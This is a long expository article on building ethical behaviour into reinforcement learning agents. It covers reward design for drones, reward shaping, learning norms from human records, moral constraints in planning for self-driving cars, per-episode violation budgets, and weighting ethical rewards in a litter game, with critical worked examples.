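The first hand-set version shows how this could happen. It gave −10 for a cell where animals would flee, 100 for the destination and 0 elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the destination is ten steps away through the animals and fourteen steps away around them, the 100 points are worth 38.7 now by the short route and 25.4 by the long one. Flying around the animals loses 13.3 points, more than the 10 lost by frightening them, so the drone flies straight through. The programmer eventually got the best results with −50 for disturbance and 10 for the destination. With those numbers, no detour can lose as many points as a disturbance. The first version therefore failed because of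 how it weighted disturbance against delay, which a programmer could have corrected without an ecological model.

The model adds knowledge that the programmer lacked, since it can show that losing a few animals from one place matters more than losing the same number from another. It also reflects a value judgment, because Rigley and colleagues chose it to represent ecocentrism, the view that an action is right if it preserves the integrity of an ecosystem. An animal-welfare charity might accept the equations but still reject the reward. The reward counts the drone's effect on populations, so a terrified animal that stays where it is adds no penalty. And because the formula squares the difference and then takes the root, an increase in a population is penalized as much as an equal decrease.

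### Rich districts and poor ones

The disaster drone should fly over the cells that most need aid. To estimate need, Rigley and colleagues borrowed three equations that Song and Park had derived in 2019 by statistical regression. With g for a cell's GDP, a for its area and n for its population, they are:

deaths = 975.8 − 0.4389g + 0.0004a + 0.0702n

people affected = 205,645 − 96.73g + 0.0954a + 18.02n

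damage cost = 17,968 + 476.6g + 0.0425a + 0.2442n

A higher GDP lowers the predicted number of deaths and of people affected, but raises the predicted cost of the damage. This makes sense as a forecast, because rich places tend to have sturdier and more expensive buildings. GDP's effect becomes a moral matter when someone combines the three predictions into one measure of need. Rigley and colleagues multiply them, assuming that all three are equally important.

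Two hypothetical cells that differ only in GDP illustrate the effect. One has a GDP of 100 and the other 500, in the formula's units. The example leaves out the small contributions of area and population.

| | Poorer cell (GDP 100) | Richer cell (GDP 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted deaths | 932 | 756 |
| Predicted people affected | 195,972 | 157,279 |
| Predicted damage cost | 65,628 | 256,269 |
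| Product, in trillions | 12.0 | 30.5 |

The richer cell has fewer deaths and fewer people in trouble, but its score is two and a half times as high, so the drone would fly there instead.

Multiplying deaths by damage cost also sets an exchange rate between them that isn't in the paper. A 1% rise in deaths raises the product as much as a 1% rise in cost. One death therefore counts as much as about 70 units of damage cost in the poorer cell and about 339 in the richer cell. One additional predicted death adds about three times as much to the richer cell's score as to the poorer cell's. On the same simplified figures, however, the score rises with GDP only up to about 700 and then falls, so whether the drone favours rich or poor districts depends on where their GDPs lie on the scale.

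Adding the three numbers would also have built in a moral theory, a different one in which a death counts the same as one person affected or one unit of damage. However the designer combines the predictions, the result measures how much damage a disaster will do, not how much good a delivery will do. The two can differ because wealthy owners of damaged buildings may have insurance, while people in a poor district may have nothing else to rely on.

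The programmer's reward for the same job was much cruder. Every grid had five "hotspots" with high populations and GDPs. The best hand-set version gave 10 for entering a hotspot, 100 for the destination and −1 for any other cell. Rigley and colleagues then compared the drones by "damage relieved", the total predicted damage in all the cells on a drone's route. The model-based drone relieved more damage than the average hand-set drone on four of the five grids, and more damage per cell on three of the five. On some grids, however, the best hand-set drone beat it on both measures.

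These results favour the model less than the averages suggest. A programmer who tries five rewards would normally use the best one, and the model-based reward did clearly better than the best one only in the game reserve. Rigley and colleagues also judged the drones by the same models that had supplied the model-based rewards, so it would be surprising if an agent trained to find high predicted damage did worse at finding it than an agent trained on something else. The 90 runs included only one for each reward on each grid, so luck in training could account for some of the differences. The experiment does support the narrower claim that results from the hand-set rewards varied a lot with the numbers the programmer chose.

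### Why subtracting a constant matters

In the disaster task, Rigley and colleagues also subtracted the highest score on the grid from every cell's score, to stop the drone from circling over badly damaged cells and collecting their rewards repeatedly. This leaves the order of the cells and the gaps between them unchanged, but it lowers the total reward of a longer run more than that of a shorter one.

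Suppose a short route crosses four cells with a score of 5 each, a long route crosses ten cells with a score of 4 each, and the highest score on the grid is 6. The short route totals 20 and the long route 40. Subtracting the highest score from every cell changes these totals to −4 and −20, so the short route becomes the better one. Subtracting c from every step of a run with T steps lowers its undiscounted return by c × T, and in this example any c above 3.33 favors the short route. If all runs have the same length, or if none of them ever ends, the subtraction lowers every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

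The subtraction may explain why some hand-set drones relieved more total damage than the model-based drone. Total damage relieved tends to grow with every cell on the route, but the shifted reward penalizes the drone for every cell except the very worst. This gives the drone an incentive to finish early, even though doing so tends to reduce the total damage relieved.

It also makes the drone fly to its destination, which was the purpose of the 50-point reward for arriving. If the researchers used the disaster formula as printed, the scores run into trillions, and 50 points make no practical difference. The drone goes to its destination because arriving ends the losses. In the defibrillator task, the same 50 points are far larger than anything else the drone can gain or lose, because survival rates lie between 0 and 1.

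The car at the intersection also has a constant of this kind. Its reward includes −0.01 for every fifth of a second, presumably to discourage dawdling. Without that term, staying put would have a return of 0, a crash −10 and a successful crossing 1, so the agent would accept up to a one-in-eleven chance of a crash. With the term, it accepts about one in six, almost double the risk, even though the term isn't about safety.

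### Hints that leave the goal alone

Designers often add rewards to help an agent learn faster, which is called reward shaping. The defibrillator drone learns nothing from a reward for reaching the patient until it first gets there by chance, so a designer might also give it a point for each step towards the patient. If there is no penalty for stepping back, the drone can then earn points forever by moving back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this sort to a common cause and described a form of shaping that avoids them.

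The designer first gives every state a number, Φ(s), called its potential. For the drone, this could be minus the distance to the patient. The extra reward for going from s to s′ is then the change in potential, with the discount factor γ applied to the later state:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If we ignore discounting, the drone gains a point for a step towards the patient and loses one for a step away, so flying in a circle earns nothing overall. Over a whole run, each potential added on one step is subtracted on the next. If the potential at the end is 0, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This total is the same for every policy and every length of run, so the shaping cannot change which policy is best.

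A designer can also safely multiply all the rewards by a positive number. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that any other change may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later described the full set of changes that preserve the best policies when the task is known.

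The disaster drone's subtraction can be put in this safe form only if there is an extra penalty for finishing. If the designer takes c from every ordinary step, the last step has to lose c / (1 − γ), which is what the drone would have lost by flying on forever. With the discount factor of 0.96 that Rigley and colleagues used, that is 25c. The best policy would then be the same as before the subtraction, so the drone would go back to circling. Rigley and colleagues had to change the best policy, which meant deciding how much aid the drone should give up in order to finish sooner. They subtracted the highest score, but the paper gives no reason to prefer this to a smaller subtraction.

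Few of the driving researchers took such precautions. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers, including eight of the ten they studied closely. None of those eight separated the hints from the actual goal or discussed whether the hints changed the best policy. One team penalised every lane change, which discourages a car from moving over for a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Another rewarded a racing car for keeping to the middle of the track, and reported that this was partly why the car failed to find the best racing line.

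### Copying ordinary decency

Other researchers ask people to rate a machine's behaviour and learn a reward from the ratings. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed an early method that needs only records of everyday human behaviour. They assume that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are trying to do. A designer could then write a reward for shopping, for example, and the machine could learn from the records that shoppers avoid knocking each other over and stop to help a lost child.

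The method estimates from the records how likely a person is to take each action in each state, Pr_H(a | s), and compares this with how likely the agent is to take it, Pr_Q(a | s). It then adds a term H(s, a) to the ordinary reward:

- H = −cₙ · D, if people almost never take the action and the agent is more likely to take it than they are;
- H = +cₚ · D, if people nearly always take the action and the agent is less likely to take it than they are;
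- H = 0 otherwise.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ Pr_Q(a | s) · log(Pr_Q(a | s) / Pr_H(a | s))

Suppose people run over an injured animal 5% of the time when they could swerve, and the agent runs it over 90% of the time. D is then about 2.4 with natural logarithms. If the agent lowers its rate to 10%, D falls to about 0.02, and the penalty almost disappears. Unlike the hints that Ng and colleagues recommend, this penalty is meant to change the best policy.

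In one of Wu and Lin's three experiments, a robot crosses a room of 10 by 10 squares to fetch some milk. It earns 20 for the step that reaches the milk and loses 1 for each earlier step. There are 16 babies on the floor, five of them crying. The robot comforts a crying baby by entering its square, but hurts any quiet baby it runs into. The ordinary reward ignores the babies, so it doesn't distinguish between the 48,620 equally short routes to the milk. With the additional term, the robot hit fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, and it learned the route about as quickly. It also comforted more babies than the people in the records did, because it could plan a route past several of them.

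In the other two experiments, the agent drove a car. In one, it learned to hit far fewer injured cats without colliding noticeably more often with other cars. In the other, it picked up more of the confused elderly people who had wandered into traffic, but earned slightly less of its ordinary reward.

Wu and Lin generated the records without human participants, using a program that moved at random but followed ethical rules, such as avoiding quiet babies 95% of the time. The experiments show that an agent can pick up rules from behaviour that contains them, but not whether recordings of real shoppers or drivers would contain the right ones. For the driving task with the cats, Wu and Lin had the simulated drivers avoid cats first and other cars second. They chose this surprising order of priority themselves, along with the values of cₙ and cₚ, which set how much weight the borrowed ethics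 gets relative to the task.

The method also treats an action as right if it is common and wrong if it is rare. Wu and Lin limit it to norms that nearly everyone follows whatever their goal, but the formula treats widespread bad habits the same way. If nearly all the drivers in the records sped past a school, an agent that slowed down there would earn a bonus for speeding up.

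## Driving past pedestrians: a moral rule as a penalty or as a limit

The drones and Wu and Lin's robots had their ethics in the reward. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, took the ethics out. In their planner the reward covers only the task, and a moral principle, ρ, sorts the possible policies into moral and immoral ones. The planner then looks for the moral policy π with the highest expected return:

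maximise Vπ, subject to ρ(π)

They give two reasons for the separation. Small changes to a reward can greatly change a planner's behaviour, and a reward that covers both task and ethics may trade one off against the other at a rate nobody intended.

The main example is a self-driving car in an invented city. At each junction, the car turns onto a city street, a county road or a highway, with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 mph. It then observes whether pedestrian traffic is light (probability 0.8) or heavy, and drives 10 mph below the limit, at the limit or 10 mph above it. The reward is minus the time taken. The model doesn't include pedestrians stepping into the road or collisions, so a reckless drive differs from a considerate one only in speed, traffic and route.

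Some earlier robots had an "ethical governor", a module that checks each action just before the robot takes it. Svegliato and colleagues object that a governor evaluates only the next step. For example, it might let the car turn towards a crowded school and start forbidding actions only after the turn. A limit on the whole policy also applies to the turn itself.

### Counting visits

A limit on a whole trip is awkward for a planner that picks the best action in each state separately, because whether the car may speed on the second road depends on what it does on the first. Svegliato and colleagues therefore use another standard way of solving an MDP. The unknowns are the expected visit counts, μ(s, a), which give the number of times the car can expect to take action a in state s during a run, with later visits discounted by γ. The planner chooses these counts to

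maximise Σ μ(s, a) · r(s, a)

where r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s. The counts cannot be negative, and they have to be possible. For every state s′,

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = d(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · μ(s, a)

Here d(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The equation requires the car to act in each state as often as it starts or arrives there. Without this constraint, the planner could assign unlimited visits to the states with the highest rewards.

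This is a linear program because it only multiplies the unknowns by constants and adds them up, so standard software can solve it. The policy's probability of taking an action in a state is the expected count of that action there divided by the expected number of visits to the state. For example, if the car is expected to visit a state 0.8 times and speed there 0.2 times, it speeds in that state with probability 0.25.

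The moral principle becomes one or more extra conditions on the counts. Suppose a trip has three roads, and speeding saves 40 seconds on the first, 30 on the second and 20 on the third. Ignoring discounting, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the expected number of times the car speeds on each road, from 0 to 1. A planner with no ethics maximises 40x₁ + 30x₂ + 20x₃ and speeds on all three. If the designer adds the condition

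x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1

the best solution is x₁ = 1 and the others 0, so the car speeds once, where it saves the most. The designer has said how much speeding is acceptable and has not had to say how many seconds a violation is worth.

### Three moral theories as limits

Svegliato and colleagues wrote three such conditions, each a deliberately simplified version of a moral theory. The first comes from divine command theory, on which an act is right or wrong because a divine being commands or forbids it. The designer lists forbidden states, and for every forbidden state f the program requires

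P(f | s, a) · μ(s, a) = 0

The planner may not take any action with any chance of leading to f. This works for a state the car can always avoid, such as "driving above the speed limit". But if the robot in the hospital corridor has even a tiny chance of hitting someone at its lowest speed, forbidding collisions this way would stop it from ever passing the side passage.

A second condition represents prima facie duties, which W. D. Ross described in 1930 as duties that can conflict and outweigh one another. The designer lists the duties, gives a penalty φ(δ, s′) for neglecting duty δ in state s′, and sets a tolerance τ for the expected total:

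Σ μ(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a) · φ(δ, s′) ≤ τ

The sum runs over all states and actions and over the duties neglected in each next state. The car neglects its duty of smooth operation when it drives slowly in light traffic. It neglects its duty of careful operation, which carries a heavier penalty, when it drives fast in any traffic or at normal speed in heavy traffic.

The third condition represents virtue ethics, on which the right act is what a virtuous person would do. The designer supplies records of exemplary drives, and μ(s, a) must be 0 unless an exemplar took action a in state s. Wu and Lin also used records of behaviour, but they turned them into a bonus or penalty that other rewards could outweigh. Under this condition, the car cannot depart from the records, so it has to avoid any state they don't cover.

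The duties reintroduce exchange rates, because their penalties determine how much dawdling counts the same as one reckless drive. These rates no longer compare ethics with travel time, but they are still moral judgements that someone has to make. The designer also decides what counts as a single violation. In this model, the car incurs one penalty per road, regardless of the road's length. At the published speeds, going 10 mph over the limit saves about 41 seconds a mile on a city street and about 6 on a highway. A car allowed one violation will therefore tend to use it on a long city street, and the condition does not account for the fact that more people may live there.

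Discounting causes a further difficulty, because the paper defines the total penalty without it but the program works with discounted visits. With a discount factor of 0.9 per action and three actions per road, a violation on the third road would count only about half as much as one on the first. For a limit of "once" to treat violations on different roads almost equally, the designer needs a discount factor very close to 1.

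### The price of morality

The car usually loses time by obeying a moral principle. Svegliato and colleagues define the price of morality as the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best policy and the value of the best moral policy:

ψ = maxₛ |Vπ*(s) − Vπρ(s)|

Here π* is the best policy without ethics and πρ is the best moral one. In a follow-up paper, *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021) explain that they preferred the largest difference to the mean or median because an average could hide a few states in which following the principle greatly reduces the policy's value.

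The table gives the price on three trips, as a percentage of the value of the best policy without ethics.

| Moral condition | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: high speed | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden: high speed, and normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
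| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplars: cautious drivers | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Exemplars: cautious drivers who also avoid highways and student areas | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

Value in this model is the negative of travel time, so a 94% loss of value means that the trip takes nearly twice as long as it would for a car that drives 10 mph over the limit on every road. The first row shows the loss from obeying the speed limit alone, which on each trip is more than two-thirds of the loss in the second row.

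The cautious exemplars reduce performance by exactly as much as the longer list of forbidden states. Both leave the car at normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic, so two rival moral theories produce the same driving. The content of a condition matters more here than the theory it is named after. The performance loss also depends on where the trip goes. Avoiding highways and the areas around the school and the college adds 72 percentage points to the loss on the second trip but only about 2 on the third.

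The calculation helps a designer predict how a principle will affect the service. It cannot show whether the principle is worth having, because it doesn't measure what pedestrians gain.

### Seven experts and one requirement

Svegliato and colleagues also tested whether limits are easier to get right than rewards. They recruited seven experts in planning and robotics who knew MDPs but not ethics, and gave them a working model of a car that drives to an office from anywhere in the city. The car could drive at high speed in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once on average, and never at high speed in heavy traffic. Each expert tried to meet this requirement once by editing the reward function and once by defining duties, penalties and a tolerance, in random order.

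Every policy made with duties met the requirement, used its one permitted violation and was otherwise as fast as possible. Most policies made with edited rewards failed. Some were too aggressive, with more than one violation and a shorter trip, and others were too cautious, with less than one violation on average and a longer trip. The experts took an average of 45 minutes to edit the reward and 24 minutes to define the duties.

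Only seven people took part, and they used software written by the researchers whose method was being tested. The requirement also favoured that method. "At most once in expectation" is already a limit on an expected total, so an expert using duties mainly had to copy it into the right fields. If the requirement had been that a minute of delay is worth a certain amount of risk, the reward would have been the natural place for it. The result supports the narrower conclusion that even people who design planners professionally have trouble turning a requirement into a penalty when it is stated as a limit.

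### Why a penalty may miss a limit

Suppose the designer replaces the limit on violations with a penalty, in seconds, for each violation. The car then speeds wherever speeding saves more time than the penalty. Speeding saves 40, 30 and 20 seconds on the three roads, so any penalty between 30 and 40 seconds gives exactly one violation. A designer who knows these savings can therefore get the right behaviour.

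On another trip, speeding might save 25, 15 and 10 seconds, and the penalty would have to be between 15 and 25. No single penalty works for both trips. With a penalty of 35, the car makes one violation on the first trip and none on the second, and with a penalty of 22 it makes two on the first and one on the second. The experts' rewards had to work from every starting point in the city, which may be why so many of their policies were too aggressive or too cautious.

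If speeding saves 30 seconds on each of the three roads, no penalty can ensure that the car speeds on exactly one, even for a single trip. With a penalty below 30, the car speeds on every road, and with a penalty above 30, it never speeds. At exactly 30, speeding on none, one, two or all three roads gives the same total, so the planner could choose any of these. With a limit of one violation, the car speeds on one road and saves 30 seconds.

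Mathematicians know this problem from constrained MDPs, which have several reward functions, one to maximise and others whose totals must reach set thresholds. A common way to solve them is to attach a multiplier, λ, to each limit and maximise

return − λ · (violations − limit)

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary MDP with a penalty of λ per violation. The designer doesn't have to guess λ, because the program adjusts it after each batch of runs, raising it if there were more violations than the limit allows and lowering it if there were fewer. In the example with equal savings, λ ends up near 30. This multiplier is correct in the sense that it gives the right value for the best achievable saving, which is also 30 seconds.

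Even the correct multiplier doesn't single out the right policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a blog post from 2020, explains that the solution to the constrained problem is one of the best policies under that multiplier, but usually not the only one. A constrained MDP may have no best policy that avoids chance, although an ordinary MDP always does. For instance, if the car may speed at most 0.5 times per trip on average, the best policy for the first three roads is to toss a coin and speed on the 40-second road on heads. Under a penalty of 40, this policy ties for best with always speeding on that road and never speeding on it.

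*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patrolling agent that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. With low weights on the two regions, the agent spends as little time in them as it can, which is half its time in total. If one region's weight is higher than the other's and exceeds 1, the agent goes to that region and stays there. At the critical weights, every possible policy scores the same.

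Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by letting the multipliers keep changing while the agent works. Each region's multiplier tracks how far the agent has fallen short of its requirement there. When the agent neglects a region for too long, that multiplier rises until the agent goes there. They prove that the agent then meets its requirements in the long run with probability 1, even though none of the policies it switches between would meet them alone.

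A reward function can also express the limit if the state records how many times the car has already sped on this trip. The designer can then set the penalty to zero for the first violation and 1,000 seconds for each later one, and the car will speed exactly once on the three equal roads. Without such a record in the state, a penalty cannot enforce a limit on the total. The experts were editing the rewards of a model they had been given, so they may not have been able to add one.

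There are also practical arguments for limits. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* that a penalty sets a trade-off, not a level, so engineers often have to find a suitable one by trial and error. In one of their tests, a program that sorts items into two classes had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 penalties they tried, across six orders of magnitude, gave an average of 70%, but 15 of 20 settings with an adjustable multiplier did. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty.

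They also argue that a limit makes accountability easier, because anyone can check whether a car kept to it, and raising it visibly changes the requirement. Lowering a penalty from 35 to 25 has the same effect on the road but looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is better for something people merely want less of, since a limit would make too sharp a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. In a fully specified problem, a designer can also calculate a penalty large enough that the planner never gains by breaking a rule. This works for rules that forbid an act entirely, but not for rules that allow it at most once.

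### One violation on average

The condition that Svegliato and colleagues solve limits the expected number of violations, which can be the same for very different patterns of driving. On the three equal roads, a car that speeds on one road every trip averages one violation and saves 30 seconds per trip. A car that speeds on all three roads every third trip, and otherwise never speeds, has the same averages, so the linear program ranks the two equally.

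The planner may even prefer the uneven policy. Suppose that speeding on one road saves only 20 seconds, because the car then has to wait at a level crossing, but speeding on both roads saves 60, because the car crosses before the barrier comes down. Speeding on both roads on half the trips saves an average of 30 seconds a trip, while speeding on one road every trip saves 20. Both policies average one violation a trip, so the planner will choose to speed on both roads half the time.

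Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, looked for this effect in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights off monsters. They set three dilemmas in which bad behaviour was supposed to pay:

- No Killing: each harmless creature the agent kills is a violation.
- Sustainability: each unit of wood it takes beyond eight is a violation.
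- Proportional Force: each hostile creature it kills from more than five squares away is a violation.

They trained agents in four ways. One used a fixed penalty for each violation, in some versions ending the episode after the first violation or the fourth. Another used a weighted sum of the game score and the penalty, with five different weights. A third had an adjustable multiplier and a limit on average violations. The fourth used a non-compensatory objective, which means that no gain in one quantity can make up for too much of another. In this case, no score can make up for going over the budget of violations in an episode. With R for the episode's score, v for its violations and k for the budget, the objective is

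u = σ(12 · (k + 0.5 − v)) · R − ρv

The function σ is almost 1 while v is within the budget and almost 0 above it, and ρ is a small penalty subtracted for each violation. With a budget of one and ρ = 1, an episode with a score of 35 is worth about 34 if the agent kills one person and about −2 if it kills two. The agent maximises the average of u over episodes, so a good episode adds to the average but cannot restore the score lost in a bad one.

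At each step, the agent's reward is the change in u since the previous step. As with the potentials of Ng, Harada and Russell, the intermediate values cancel in the sum, leaving only the total for the episode. The agent's input also includes its running totals, because its decisions depend on whether it has already used its budget.

The four methods looked the same on average. When Singh and colleagues plotted mean score against mean violations, all the agents fell on roughly one curve, and avoiding nearly all killings lowered each method's score by about 16%. They had expected the methods to look alike because averages depend only on expected visit counts, and those counts don't show which visits happened in the same episode.

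Counting violations episode by episode revealed differences. The table compares three agents with similar scores on No Killing, each over about 2,400 episodes.

| Objective | Mean score | Episodes with more than one killing | Mean killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compensatory, budget of one | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Multiplier, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
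| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The non-compensatory agent kept to its budget in 99.6% of episodes. To test whether access to its running totals explained this, Singh and colleagues gave the same totals to a weighted-sum agent. That agent did no better than other weighted-sum agents, so the objective seems to be responsible.

The gap between the first two rows is small, though, and the last row overstates the third agent's fault. Singh and colleagues treat its higher score as an advantage, but on a shared curve a higher score comes with more violations. Some of its bad episodes are therefore due to its position on the curve, not its training.

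On Sustainability, the non-compensatory agent went over its budget in 10% of episodes, against 55% for the multiplier agent with the nearest score. The gap between the agents was much larger here, but the budget held much less reliably, and one of the three training runs had collapsed. Proportional Force couldn't test the budget, because even an agent with no ethical training hardly ever attacked from a distance. The claim that the budget holds in effectively every episode therefore rests on one dilemma in one game.

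Singh and colleagues argue that ethical limits should apply to each episode because good conduct in one does not undo harm in another. That is true, but good conduct within the same episode doesn't undo harm either. If every killing is equally bad, ten episodes with one killing each are no better than one episode with ten. A limit per episode therefore needs another reason. Harm may compound, as when an agent strips a whole forest, or each episode may involve a different person who has a claim to protection. A hospital robot's care with earlier patients does not excuse harming a later one. Singh and colleagues agree that an average limit is enough for a budget of electricity or bandwidth.

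Someone also has to decide where an episode ends, because a car allowed one violation per trip may speed far more often in a day of short errands than in one long drive.

### When no policy meets the limit

A set of limits may rule out every policy, in which case the linear program has no solution. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable. They advise the developer to reconsider the moral implications and to change the model or the ethical condition only if that seems safe. In a follow-up paper, Nashed and colleagues found scenarios that had a solution under some moral principles but not under others.

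With an adjustable multiplier, the sign that a limit is impossible to meet is less direct. The program keeps raising λ because the violations never fall to the limit, and Ramirez and colleagues note that such endless growth often means the limit cannot be met. Engineers commonly cap the multiplier, as Singh and colleagues did, and once λ reaches the cap it works as a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty gives no sign that the limit is impossible, because a sum of rewards always has a best policy. The car would drive off and break the rule whenever doing so increased its total reward.

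The driving model avoids the problem for its forbidden states and its duties, because the car can stay at home. A parked car never speeds, and it neglects neither duty, since both apply only on the road. The car leaves only because the planner is rewarded for saving time. If the car were an ambulance, a designer might add a duty to reach the patient within eight minutes, and on some calls no route would meet both that limit and the speed limit. The designer would have to give the planner an instruction for those calls in advance, such as which limit to relax first and by how much, and would then be setting an exchange rate again.

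## The litter game: calculating how much weight ethics needs

A designer who has to weigh ethics against a task can try to calculate how much weight ethics needs instead of guessing. In 2021, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar presented a method for this in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The designer writes one reward for the task and another for ethics, multiplies the ethical reward by a weight, and adds the two. This is a form of scalarisation, or turning several rewards into one number. The method finds how large the weight must be for ethical behaviour to earn the highest total. The researchers call this step "ethical embedding" and illustrate it with a small game about litter.

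### Litter on the way to work

In the Public Civility Game, two agents start side by side on a grid and head for their own destinations. A piece of litter blocks the way of the agent on the left, the one that learns. On each step, this agent can move forward, left or right, or push the litter in one of those directions if the litter is in front of it. It can push the litter into one of two wastebaskets or just out of its way, in which case the litter may hit the other agent.

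The neighbour follows a fixed routine of walking straight ahead, except that it has a 50% chance of standing still on the first step. The state records the positions of both agents and the litter.

| Reward | Event | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | The agent reaches its destination | 20 |
| Individual | Any other step | −1 |
| Normative | The agent pushes the litter onto its neighbour | −10 |
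| Evaluative | The agent pushes the litter into a wastebasket | 10 |

The individual reward covers the agent's own goal. The normative reward penalises violations of a norm and is never positive, while the evaluative reward is for praiseworthy acts and is never negative. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) uses both kinds of ethical reward because philosophers have argued that some acts, such as charity, are good without being required, or "supererogatory". Older moral theories sorted acts only into required, forbidden and neutral ones. In the game, a norm forbids hitting the neighbour with the litter. The agent may push the litter aside if it hits nobody, but only putting it in a basket earns praise.

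The paper defines a policy as ethical if no other policy has a higher normative or evaluative return. An ethical-optimal policy has the highest individual return of all ethical policies. In the litter game, an agent following this policy always puts the litter in a basket, never hits the neighbour, and within those limits reaches its destination as fast as possible.

This definition partly removes the distinction the two ethical rewards were meant to capture. Using the basket is supposed to be good but optional, yet a policy that uses it only on some mornings does not count as ethical. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their definition may seem too restrictive, but say they need it to guarantee the result.

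### Calculating the weight

The agent has many possible policies, but most of them are never the best choice. The method first finds the policies that are best under at least one weighting of the individual and ethical rewards, a set known as the convex hull. If each policy is a point on a graph, with its individual return on one axis and its ethical return on the other, these policies lie on the outer edge of the cloud of points. (A policy inside the edge may be a sensible compromise and still lose under every weighting.)

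To find the hull, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues adapt an existing version of the planning calculation that gives each state a value. The program keeps every pair of returns that could be best from that state under some weight, instead of a single value. In the litter game, only three policies remain. The ethical return in the table is the sum of the normative and evaluative returns.

| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return | Best when the weight is |
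|---|---|---|---|
| Uncivil | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 1.2 | between 0.52 and 0.70 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.70 |

The paper describes the uncivil agent as throwing the litter away without caring about the consequences, and the regimented one as obeying the norm against hitting the neighbour. Since the discount factor is 0.7, we can also work out roughly what each agent does from its returns. An agent that arrives on its fourth step has an individual return of −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 0.343 × 20, or 4.67, which matches the uncivil policy. That policy's ethical return of −5 fits a push on the first step that hits the neighbour half the time. The ethical agent's returns fit a run in which it puts the litter in the basket on the fifth step and arrives on the sixth. The regimented agent's returns fit a policy that does the same in half its runs, and in the other half doesn't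 put the litter in the basket and arrives a step earlier.

The designer now needs a weight at which neither of the other policies can match the ethical one. For each of them, the weight has to be greater than what the agent gains on its own goal divided by what it loses in ethics:

weight > (V₀ − V₀*) / (Vₑ* − Vₑ)

Here V₀ and Vₑ are the individual and ethical returns of the policy in question, and the asterisks mark those of the ethical-optimal policy.

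- Uncivil: (4.67 − 0.59) / (2.4 + 5) = 0.55
- Regimented: (1.43 − 0.59) / (2.4 − 1.2) = 0.70

Any weight above 0.70 is therefore enough, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used 0.71. They trained a Q-learning agent with this weight for 5,000 rounds. Its returns settled at 0.59 and 2.4 in fewer than 1,500 rounds, showing that it had learned the ethical policy.

By the same reasoning, a suitable weight always exists if an ethical policy does. Every unethical policy has a lower ethical return than the ethical-optimal policy, so a large enough weight will make it worse overall. A finite problem has a finite number of policies that don't involve chance, so the designer can choose a weight large enough for all of them. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that the program only needs to compare the ethical-optimal policy with the policy on the hull that has the next-highest ethical return.

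In the litter game, that is the regimented policy, which never hits anyone. The agent needs a weight of 0.70 to use the basket every time. If the designer only wanted to protect the neighbour, any weight above 0.52 would be enough.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof shows that the agent will maximise the ethical reward, but not that the designer wrote the right one. For example, the game penalises the agent only if the litter lands on the neighbour, so leaving it directly in the neighbour's path is not penalised.

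There must also be a policy that maximises both the normative and evaluative returns. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compare this with the philosophical principle that "ought implies can". They write that two ethical rewards prevent an agent from collecting praise while ignoring norms, but the algorithm adds them with equal weight, so the protection comes from the assumption that the two rewards never conflict.

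Suppose the agent could either put one piece of litter in a basket without hitting anyone, or put three pieces in but hit the neighbour once. Ignoring discounting, the first option has an ethical return of 10, and the second has 30 − 10 = 20. No policy would be ethical by the definition, because neither option both bins the most litter and avoids hitting the neighbour. An agent that maximised the sum would hit the neighbour, and increasing the ethical weight would strengthen that preference.

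The 2022 version also excludes contradictory norms. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues borrow an argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that in a true moral dilemma there are good arguments for every solution, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. This may be reasonable when the norms are perfectly tied, but norms can also conflict when one clearly matters more, and then the agent needs a way to tell which.

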